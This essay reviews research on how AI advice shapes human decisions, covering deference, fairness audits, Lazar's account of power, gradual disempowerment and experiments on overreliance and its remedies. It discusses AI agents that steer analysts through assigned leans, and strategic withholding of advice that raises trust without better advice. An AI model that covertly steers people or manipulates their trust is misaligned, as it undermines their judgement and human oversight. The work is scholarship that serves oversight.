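The track-record argument for deference does not apply to moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much to sacrifice for an ageing parent, because nobody can score a system's answers to them. A system might still help by pointing out a consideration a person had missed, but if it persuades her, she has not deferred. The argument also does not apply to judgement calls like those in the farming experiment, where an analyst who goes along with the agent on how to weight the farms neither gains nor loses accuracy.

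Deference is hardest to assess when a professional has a duty to judge but a system would be more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when lives or fundamental interests are at stake, people keep a human in the process so that someone considers the reasons in the particular case and can use them to justify the decision. They borrow the idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics hold that a machine cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills. An official who acknowledges evidence against the system's output, but defends following it because the system is usually right, has not given the kind of justification her role requires. They suggest that if the output is wrong, her error is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

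The people affected may see it differently, since a patient with a tumour mainly wants it found. In the numerical example, a doctor who insists on her own judgement in half of her disagreements with the system gets 10 more patients in every 100 wrong. She could not plausibly tell those patients that she had respected their dignity by thinking for herself. Raz similarly argued, against philosophers who regard moral independence as an absolute duty, that it can be immoral to insist on acting on one's own judgement when one will act worse as a result.

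The argument that an AI system is usually right is a strong reason to defer to it in diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right and the patient clearly has an interest in it. The argument is much weaker in sentencing, because people can't agree on the correct outcome until somebody has decided how much youth, remorse or the risk of reoffending should count. Defendants also have an interest in hearing reasons they can dispute, and "the score is usually right" gives them very little to argue with. A judge can reasonably defer on questions with a checkable answer, such as the probability of another offence, but still owes the defendant the judge's own decision on the sentence.

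Even in diagnosis, the reply leaves out one reason for doctors to keep forming their own opinions. If every doctor follows the system and stops forming a view, nobody will notice when it begins to fail on a new kind of patient. But a doctor can guard against this without acting on her opinion in each case. She can record that she disagreed and still treat the patient as the system recommends, unless she has evidence that the system lacked or knows that it does badly on such cases.

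## How does influence differ from fairness, transparency and explainability?

Whether an official should defer to an AI system concerns one person and one source of advice. The people her decisions affect have other questions about the system, and for about a decade researchers and regulators have grouped most of these under fairness, transparency and explainability.

Fairness concerns whether a system treats people, and especially groups of people, as equals. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recounts the best-known case, which involves COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Yet COMPAS did meet another standard, under which people with the same score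 should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. The two standards can conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 60 per cent of people with high scores and 10 per cent of people with low scores reoffend. If 60 people in the first group and only 20 in the second have high scores, people with the same score are still equally likely to reoffend in both groups. But among people who do not reoffend, the score wrongly flags 24 of 60 in the first group (40 per cent) and 8 of 80 in the second (10 per cent). Both standards compare people with one another, as most definitions of fairness do.

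Transparency concerns what outsiders can find out about a system, such as whether an organisation uses one, who built it, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) gives three reasons why people cannot understand many systems. Companies keep the systems secret, the systems are too complex for any one person to grasp, and machine learning finds patterns that make little sense even to experts. Publishing documents about a system ends the secrecy but does not make the system simpler.

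Explainability concerns why a system produced a particular output. Lazar defines explaining a decision as communicating information that lets a given audience reach a justified understanding of it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent her the money if her income had been £2,000 higher. A feeling of understanding is not enough, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to the applicant.

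### A benefits system that passes every test

Suppose a welfare ministry buys an AI system to recommend who should receive a disability allowance. The law grants the allowance to people with "serious difficulty in daily life". Of every 1,000 applications, 900 are clear, and the system gets 98 per cent of those right. In the other 100, the evidence and the wording of the law would support either decision. The system treats every ethnic group alike. The ministry has published the training data, the test results and the cut-off score. Each applicant receives a true explanation, for example that she scored 41 for daily difficulty and needed 50. Officials approve all 1,000 recommendations.

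Suppose also that officials working alone would have granted 50 of the 100 borderline applications, and that the system grants 20. Then 30 people in every 1,000 are refused an allowance they would otherwise have received. An accuracy test cannot count these refusals as errors, since borderline cases have no right answer. A fairness audit finds the same refusal rate in every group. The documents are complete and the explanations are true. Yet the ministry has become much stricter in borderline cases without parliament, the minister or the officials deciding that it should. Noticing this would require comparing the decisions with those officials would have made without the system, which none of the established checks does.

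The ministry may still have good reason to keep the system. If officials alone get 90 per cent of the clear cases right, the system prevents 72 errors in every 1,000 applications. It also stops borderline applicants from succeeding because a lenient official happens to open their file. But accuracy in the clear cases does not show how strict the ministry should be in borderline ones.

Narayanan makes a similar point by asking whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining someone before trial on a prediction means locking her up for what she might do, and people can object to that even if courts apply it evenly. He also discusses vendors of hiring software, who advertise that their products have passed bias audits. He knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether the scores predict how well people do the job. When investigators digitally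 added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. A tool like that could treat every group equally and still choose among candidates arbitrarily.

### Power and its justification

A philosophical account of power helps explain what these checks leave out. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, says that one person has power over another if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can act on his interests, his options, or his beliefs and desires. In Lazar's example, a woman wants an employee of a rival firm to give her the firm's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she harms his interests directly. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she takes away his option of staying silent unharmed. If she shows him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society, she changes what he believes and wants.

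The imagined benefits system works in more than one of these ways. It changes what officials believe about an application, which in turn affects the applicant's interests. If it also suggests which benefits people should apply for, it changes their options.

Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much difference it makes to a person, scope is how much of her life it covers, and concentration is how many people are subject to the same power. The benefits system has a high degree of power over an applicant who depends on the allowance, but only in one part of her life. A popular chatbot may change each user's views very little, but it can do so on almost any subject and for a very large number of people.

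In his view, power is not necessarily bad, but it always needs justifying because it can limit people's freedom, put some people above others and weaken a community's control over its own affairs. His three standards are that power must serve justified ends ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how") and be exercised by people who have the right to do so ("who"). Proper procedures include applying rules consistently, giving reasons and letting people challenge decisions.

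Fairness belongs mainly under "what" because it concerns whether outcomes are just, although treating like cases alike is also a matter of procedure. Explanation belongs mainly under "how". Transparency helps with "how" and "who" because a record of who chose the cut-off score lets citizens see whether that person was entitled to choose it, though the record does not make them entitled.

The importance of asking who decides is clearest when the decision itself may have been a good one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace infected people's contacts. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple to work well on most phones, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into the authorities' own contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy and public health correctly. He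 objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that choice.

Better procedures don't remove this objection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board gives reasons and can make the rules less arbitrary. Abiri argues that this can justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should have so much power over public debate in the first place. By legitimacy he means that the people subject to power believe it is rightful, so his argument is partly a prediction that they will resist even a system that works well.

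In the imagined ministry, the supplier's engineers may have picked the cut-off because it gave the best results on the clear cases. If the minister had seen the figures and openly chosen the stricter policy, the system would have had the same influence on officials, and the same 30 people would have lost the allowance. They would still have reason to oppose the policy, but they would know the minister was responsible and could vote against her.

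### Does the system or its maker hold the power?

Lazar also proposes a test for whether an AI system itself has power. A system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that applies fixed rules fails the test, because the people who wrote or installed the rules control it. A system may pass if it learned its behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control. Lazar thinks that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. He does not claim that they are conscious or morally responsible.

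Lazar is more cautious in a note to *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), where he writes that a person's relation to a bot is still ultimately a relation with the people who design or deploy it, though he expects that generative AI may change this.

Most of the disagreement is about effective control, which is a matter of degree. The researchers in the farming experiment assigned each agent its lean, so any power over the analysts was theirs. The company behind X likewise controlled the instruction that tilted the explanations of posts in the Oxford study. It is harder to say who controls a lean that emerges from training. The developer could probably reduce it but may not know it exists. A developer in that position lacks effective control but is still not excused, because it was better placed than anyone else to look for the lean. Saying that the system holds the power would leave the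 people it affects with nobody to complain to, so in practice it is more useful to ask who could have found the lean and changed it.

### Influence before the decision

Officials can approve or refuse only what a system presents to them, after somebody has already decided what it should predict. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems often begin to exercise authority at this earlier point, when need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score and opportunity an eligibility threshold. These choices determine which applications look reasonable before anyone judges them.

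*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines an algorithm that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's treatment would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so at any given score Black patients were sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A fairness audit exposed the poor choice of target because the harm fell more heavily on one group. If cost had been an equally bad measure of need for everybody, comparing groups would not have revealed the problem.

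Narayanan explains why such choices easily escape notice. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators usually work out how much they value speed or accuracy while comparing particular policies, rather than agreeing on their values first. A predictive system needs a goal in advance, and engineers sometimes pick whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan's example is the allocation of organs for transplant, which now gives more weight to the total benefit from each organ and less to other considerations, such as what patients deserve. He thinks this large change in medical ethics happened without much public awareness or debate.

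Ji is mainly concerned with decisions that shape a whole life, such as choosing a career. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called it "opting" when a person knowingly faces such a choice, and "drifting" when she enters a new life through circumstance or inertia. Ji argues that an AI system can make drifting look like opting. For example, a student may choose computer science because a system ranks it as her best prospect, even though AI is also reducing the simpler programming work that graduates used to start with. She has made a choice, but the ranking made her future look more certain than it was.

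Ji argues that the usual safeguards begin too late for this problem. Human oversight focuses more on whether the official uses the system well than on the person whose life the decision affects. Explanations that tell a refused applicant what to change help her meet the system's target but not question whether it is worth meeting.

This criticism is fair, although paper forms and school examinations set categories long before computers did, and the Polish government could have sorted unemployed people into three groups without a score. AI adds the ability to vary the options from person to person and change them at any time. Two applicants who compare their experiences may not realise that the system offered them different options. Ji relies on philosophical argument and examples, so the paper does not show how often people would have chosen differently if they had been offered more options.

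### Influence across many decisions

A lean that does little harm in one office can matter much more when every office shares it. Suppose 100 research teams must each choose between two equally defensible methods, and would split evenly without an agent. Suppose also that an agent's lean determines 72 per cent of such choices, as in the farming experiment. If each team's agent leans at random, the leans cancel out and about 50 teams choose each method. If all the agents lean the same way, about 86 teams choose the favoured method.

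Each team has used a respectable method, and a reviewer who checks one study will find nothing wrong with it. But anyone who reads all 100 will see something close to a consensus, and may mistake it for 86 independent judgements. In the earlier example, the average gain was 2 per cent with one way of counting farms and 6 per cent with another. If the teams split evenly between the two, readers would see that the result depends on the method. A shared lean would hide most of this disagreement. Real leans may be weaker than the ones researchers assigned, and rival products may lean in different directions, so 86 is only an illustration.

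The same thing can happen to applicants. Suppose any one official would approve a borderline application half the time, and an applicant can try three different programmes. If three officials decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse her is 1 in 8. If all three follow the same system, it is 1 in 2. The average number of approvals per applicant is the same in both cases, but with a shared system half the applicants get all three and half get none. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one arbitrary decision may do a person no great wrong, but the same arbitrary rule can shut her out of a whole area of life if many institutions use it.

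When many decision-makers rely on the same system, whoever controls it can also influence their decisions deliberately. Lazar notes that in the past nobody could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once except through legislation and the courts. The head of Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another, even though each judge could still overrule the score.

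Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The situational disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations concerns one person's beliefs, values and actions, whereas gradual disempowerment would be a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all three serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy, create, vote and carry out orders. As AI takes over more of this activity, people lose both their formal means of control and the leverage they had from being needed. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape politics.

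Experiments on individual advice cannot test this argument, because it is about the future and depends on whether institutions would still respond to people whose labour and cooperation they no longer needed. The imagined ministry shows a small part of the mechanism. A government that wants to cut benefits harshly normally has to persuade thousands of officials to cooperate, and some will object, delay or talk to journalists. Officials who approve whatever an AI system recommends are a much weaker check on the government.

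### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

Early experiments gave only limited support to the idea that explanations protect decision-makers from bad advice by giving them something to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online workers judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI system 84 per cent. People who saw the system's answer and its stated confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

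Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that an explanation can help when it makes a suggestion much easier to check. In the first experiment, 340 people received suggested exits, and half of them also saw the suggested route highlighted. Highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no measurable difference in the smaller ones. A wrong route passed through a wall, so people could check it quickly instead of searching the maze, but most explanations do not make errors that easy to spot.

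Language models changed the question, because they add reasons to almost any answer. These reasons make a case that the answer is correct but need not describe how the model reached it, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their study had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a model's help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could follow but not solve, and half of the model's answers were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) again used law school questions, and the model got four in ten wrong. The table compares people who saw only the answer with people who also saw an explanation supporting it,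 and includes the corresponding figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted, without and with an explanation | Wrong answers rejected, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67% and 78% | 22% and 17% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 70% and 75% | 40% and 38% |
| Palod and colleagues | 61% and 75% | 47% and 42% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 63% and 89% | 28% and 48% |

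Explanations made people accept more right answers in all four experiments. In three of them, people also rejected slightly fewer wrong ones, although the difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* could easily be due to chance. The rejection figures for Palod and colleagues are calculated from the accuracy they report. They had only 25 people in each group, and their conclusion that explanations increase false trust does not fit their measure of it. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer did best, accepting 68 per cent of right answers and rejecting 53 per cent of wrong ones.

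Cohen and colleagues' result is the main evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. People who saw the explanations answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the gain was large. A separate study of 27 people found no such gain on visual puzzles. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, and adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8 per cent). The results probably differ because a description of a visual pattern is harder to check than a verbal argument, which a reader can test step by step against the question.

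In other recent experiments, people relied on AI more without becoming more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. People followed the model more often when it added a neutrally worded explanation to its prediction, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

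Explanations can also make people neglect what only they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. In the second half of the task, they could see how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, which counted for more than education or experience. They were told that the AI system did not have this information, so they had good reason to override it. Participants agreed with the system 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and about 81.5 per cent when they also saw its reasoning. The personality information improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they did not see the reasoning, but by only 15.0 points when they saw the longer version of it.

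Explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the explanations of wrong answers look worse. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, and readers find its explanation convincing for 90 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Convincing explanations then accompany 54 right answers and 32 wrong ones. A convincing explanation therefore raises the chance that the answer is right only from 60 to 63 per cent, while an unconvincing one lowers it to 43 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it did not, though the set of self-contradictory explanations was small. One of these supported the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population by giving figures of 213 million and 430 million,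 which put Brazil's share at about half.

Explanations provide no such clues on judgement calls, because there is no error to reveal. A good explanation of a judgement call is a good argument for one side. In the farming experiment, the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments had understood its explanations very well.

### Is influence a separate problem?

Influence is distinct from autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own beliefs and actions, and from accountability, which means that somebody has to answer for a decision. Both help to explain why influence matters, but influence can cause harm even when both are intact. An official in the imagined ministry may have read the system's reasons, agreed with them and refused the application willingly, so her autonomy is intact. She is also accountable, because she signed the decision and has to defend it on appeal. The 30 applicants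 still lose their allowance because of a lean that nobody chose.

Autonomy and accountability can fail even when an AI system has no influence. A ministry that forbids officials to depart from a score limits their autonomy even if they would have agreed with every recommendation, and a committee can avoid accountability by meeting in secret. Influence is the difference an AI system makes to people's decisions, which researchers can estimate. Autonomy and accountability are among the values people use to judge whether that influence is acceptable. Influence can have large effects even when no individual has much to complain about, as when a chatbot very slightly shifts the views of each of millions of voters.

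A stronger argument for explainability is that an explanation lets people contest a recommendation. In Australia, the automated system Robodebt sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. Lazar describes how a class action revealed that the system had relied on averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied. Nobody could have challenged that rule without knowing about it. Narayanan likewise blames many of the worst failures on missing protections such as explanations and appeals, especially where governments used faulty data to accuse people of welfare fraud.

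Explanation is therefore necessary, but an applicant can contest only what she has some reason to think is wrong. If the ministry correctly tells her that she scored 41 and needed 50, she has no error to point out. The official who hears her appeal may consult the same system. Appeals also work in only one direction, since people who receive an allowance because the system leans towards leniency will not complain. Lazar's version of the argument partly meets these difficulties. He thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that these should cover how the whole system decides and who authorised it. Such an account would reveal the ministry's stricter policy if it included what officials decided before they used the system. To give that account, the ministry would first have to measure the system's influence.

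A final objection is that influence through good reasons is harmless. This is often true for one person and one decision. Someone persuaded by a sound argument is usually better informed than before, and it would be absurd to require teachers and newspapers to get authorisation to persuade people. Lazar's definition of power includes showing someone true evidence, so it cannot by itself separate the troubling cases from the ordinary ones.

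Two features of AI advice weaken the objection. A person may hear only one of two equally good arguments, as the analysts in the farming experiment did. A single system can also give the same argument to a whole profession. A lecturer who presents one side of an open question influences her students, but they will have other lecturers, and other universities will teach the question differently. If most analysts take their arguments from one model, they are much less likely to meet a colleague who has heard the other side.

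## What reduces undue influence, and at what cost?

An AI system can pass tests of fairness, transparency and explainability and still change decisions in ways nobody chose, so reducing undue influence requires separate measures. The decision-maker, her organisation and the system's developer can all take them. Nearly all the measures take time, and many lead people to reject good advice along with bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, found that making people think before they accept advice and offering a second opinion tended to help, while several other measures had no effect or made matters worse.

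### Warnings, training and rewards

Warnings are the easiest measure to implement. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people answered law school logic questions or estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. Some saw a permanent disclaimer. For others, the system highlighted the most uncertain words in its answer, or implied the answer without stating it. All three measures reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after deciding poorly whether to rely on the model.

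A warning that applies equally to every answer can make people less accurate. In the earlier example, the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the user is right 70 per cent of the time alone. If she uses its answer on 95 per cent of questions and her own on the rest, she gets 89 per cent right. If a disclaimer makes her use its answer on only 85 per cent of questions, she gets 87 per cent right.

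Training can be more specific. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did much worse when the model's recommendations contained errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including in training cases the system is known to get wrong, which would show staff what its mistakes look like. The organisation first has to find those cases, and look for new ones whenever the developer updates the model.

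Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check. It helped most when they could find the mistake by thinking harder, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the pay came with feedback. It helped less with the film questions, because payment cannot make people remember details such as the colour of a uniform. Outside the laboratory, employers can reward accuracy only if they know who was right. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to learn how an investment performed.

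### Thinking before accepting the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgement. Similar measures in software, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make a person request the AI system's advice, wait for it, or commit to their own answer before seeing it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early and influential test with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI system gave the right suggestion for three meals out of four. For the fourth, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient instead of the one with the most carbohydrates. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient, and how often they followed the system when it was wrong.

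| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the system was wrong. It also barely changed accuracy over all the meals, apparently because participants rejected some good suggestions too. The figures in the table imply that when the system was right, people answered correctly about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and about 67 per cent with it. These numbers are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the five-point difference could be due to chance.

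Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the system was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent at finding both the right ingredient and its best replacement. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance, although both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

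Friction uses up people's goodwill as well as their time. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing versions more complex than the plain ones. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Employees will probably switch such features off if they can.

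Committing to an answer first did not help the veterinary radiologists tell good advice from bad, but it may be more useful for judgement calls. The analysts in the farming experiment who had already taken a side were less influenced by the agent, though that may not have been the reason. An employer could test whether committing first reduces the agent's influence by randomly selecting some analysts to write down their methods before opening the agent, which would take a few minutes per project.

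### Written reasons for accepting advice

At Nesta, a British innovation charity, Caldwell and Wisdom tested a prototype agent that handled heat pump installers' dealings with electricity network operators. Users often approved its actions without careful review, especially when the system looked highly automated.

Many offices would make this worse by requiring written reasons only when staff override a recommendation. In the earlier example, the clerk's burden was 20 for accepting a wrong score and 25 for overriding it. Suppose paperwork accounts for 15 of those 25. If she also has to write reasons for accepting a score, the burden of accepting the wrong one rises to 35, so she overrides it.

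*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this kind of rule in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and the researchers instructed a language model, GPT-4.1, to suggest eight revisions to it, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief reason each time.

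The students who were required to write reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent in the other group. They also accepted 86 per cent of the sound ones, compared with 81 per cent, so the rule did not make them more suspicious of AI suggestions in general. Both groups had seen a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but the note alone did not stop the other group from accepting most of the flawed suggestions.

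The reasons were often shallow. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding", and some students repeated a single reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Having to write any reason may have slowed them down enough to notice the errors. This was also an anonymous class activity, whereas staff who write hundreds of reasons a month may soon start pasting in a stock phrase.

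Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from 121 to 297 seconds. That is about 22 extra seconds per suggestion, or about 37 minutes per 100 suggestions. When half the suggestions are flawed, as in the experiment, the rule prevents 12 bad acceptances per 100 suggestions, which takes about 3 extra minutes for each one prevented. If only 5 per cent were flawed and students behaved the same way, it would prevent 1.2 per 100, which would take about half an hour for each.

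Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how such requirements each make a particular decision easier to review but together cause delay and defensive paperwork. American regulators took three years to change a single number in an air quality standard and wrote a 200-page explanation. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems, which would shift some of the effort from individual decisions to the system. One audit can serve thousands of decisions, but auditing the system alone will not show how much it influences the officials who use it.

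### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

The share of recommendations that reviewers accept doesn't by itself show how good their oversight is. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will accept 99 per cent of its recommendations, about the same share as the Polish clerks did. Managers may still be tempted to judge oversight by this rate because acceptances are easy to count.

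A lower acceptance rate is no better as evidence that undue influence has fallen. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a right recommendation always causes an error and rejecting a wrong one always prevents an error.

| Official | Acceptance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Total errors |
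|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 90% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rejects 100 cases at random | 90% | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The careful official and the one who rejects cases at random have the same acceptance rate. The official who accepts everything looks the most negligent but makes fewer errors than the one who rejects at random.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that auditors read individual cases and examine the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, as well as rejection rates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve only the appearance of control. It suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often staff refer cases to someone senior, and whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

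Review times give some information about how carefully people check suggestions. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted all eight suggestions without having to give reasons took a median of 53 seconds, less than half as long as the others in their group. But students who accepted everything and had to give reasons took 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who didn't have to give any. Auditors can therefore compare times only between people doing the same task. If managers set a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving a file open while they do something else.

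Auditors can also ask a second official to decide a sample of the cases in which the first official accepted the recommendation, without showing the second official what it was. This takes a great deal of work when errors are rare, because the sample must be large. If 2 per cent of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about 13 per cent of the time.

### Planted errors and hidden recommendations

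Planting known errors is a cheaper way to learn whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts fake weapons or other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) explains that the technique monitors screeners' performance, and cites evidence that it also improves their vigilance.

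An office could use planted errors to estimate how many real ones it misses. Suppose its staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 per cent, and 12 real errors in the same month. If they catch the same share of real errors, there were about 20 and they missed about 8. If real errors are harder to spot and staff catch only 40 per cent of them, there were about 30 and they missed about 18.

Planted errors therefore have to be as subtle as real ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested volunteers on pairs of faces that commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers could catch false matches but caught fewer when the algorithm was on a stricter security setting, which makes sense because a strict setting lets through only the pairs that look most alike. Better systems may likewise leave reviewers with errors that are harder to notice, and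 a test with obvious mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch them.

Planting errors in AI recommendations to test staff has other drawbacks. Staff spend time on false cases, somebody has to remove each planted error before it affects a real person, and staff who expect traps may start to reject sound recommendations. The method also cannot test influence on judgement calls, where there is no error to plant.

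For judgement calls, an organisation could hide the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions, as researchers did with judges in Dane County. In the imagined benefits ministry, officials working alone would grant half the borderline applications, while the system would grant a fifth. With 60 borderline files in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Officials lose the system's help on files where its recommendation is hidden, but the ministry can limit that loss by leaving clear cases out of the test.

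### Changing what the system shows

Much of this friction is unnecessary if the system shows people where to be careful. Hedging in the first person helped participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, and a forecast can give a range instead of a single number. Sources give readers something outside the answer to check. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier work found that sources, unlike explanations, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

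A system can also present the case for both options. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw arguments for and against an answer judged most accurately whether it was correct, although the groups were small and the exam problems had right answers. On a judgement call, presenting both sides would directly address the problem in the farming experiment, where each analyst heard a good argument for only one option. However, the reader has more to read, and the system can still favour one side through the order or strength of its arguments. Where one answer is plainly wrong, a well-written defence of it may also persuade some readers.

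Another possibility is for the system to narrow the options instead of recommending one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. The system reduced the available moves to a smaller set and left the player to choose among them. Players with this help did about 30 per cent better than people without it, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent behind the system did alone. Because the game had a score, the researchers could tell whether the system was removing the right moves. A housing officer may have no such check, and a system that removed the hardship fund from her options would rule it out before she began to choose.

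Systems can also decline to advise. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, each with two good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI system's response and could then switch. For one group, the system always gave advice. The other group learned that the system would advise only when its advice was likely to be useful. On two of the first six decisions, this group saw only "No advice available". Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

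Among the 115 people who rated themselves most expert in finance, the system's earlier silence raised acceptance of that later advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. The two effects almost exactly cancel out, so the average alone would have suggested that silence made no difference. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that fewer interruptions leave them more willing to listen. Part of the difference may have arisen because, on the two decisions where the system was silent for one group, it recommended the alternative good option to the other group, which may have irritated people who had already chosen well.

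Withholding advice therefore made the confident participants easier to influence. Sometimes this gained them nothing, because when they had already chosen one of the good options, the system recommended the other. The researchers picked at random which decisions the system gave no advice on, but participants believed that the system was being selective. A company could use the same method to raise its product's standing without improving its advice.

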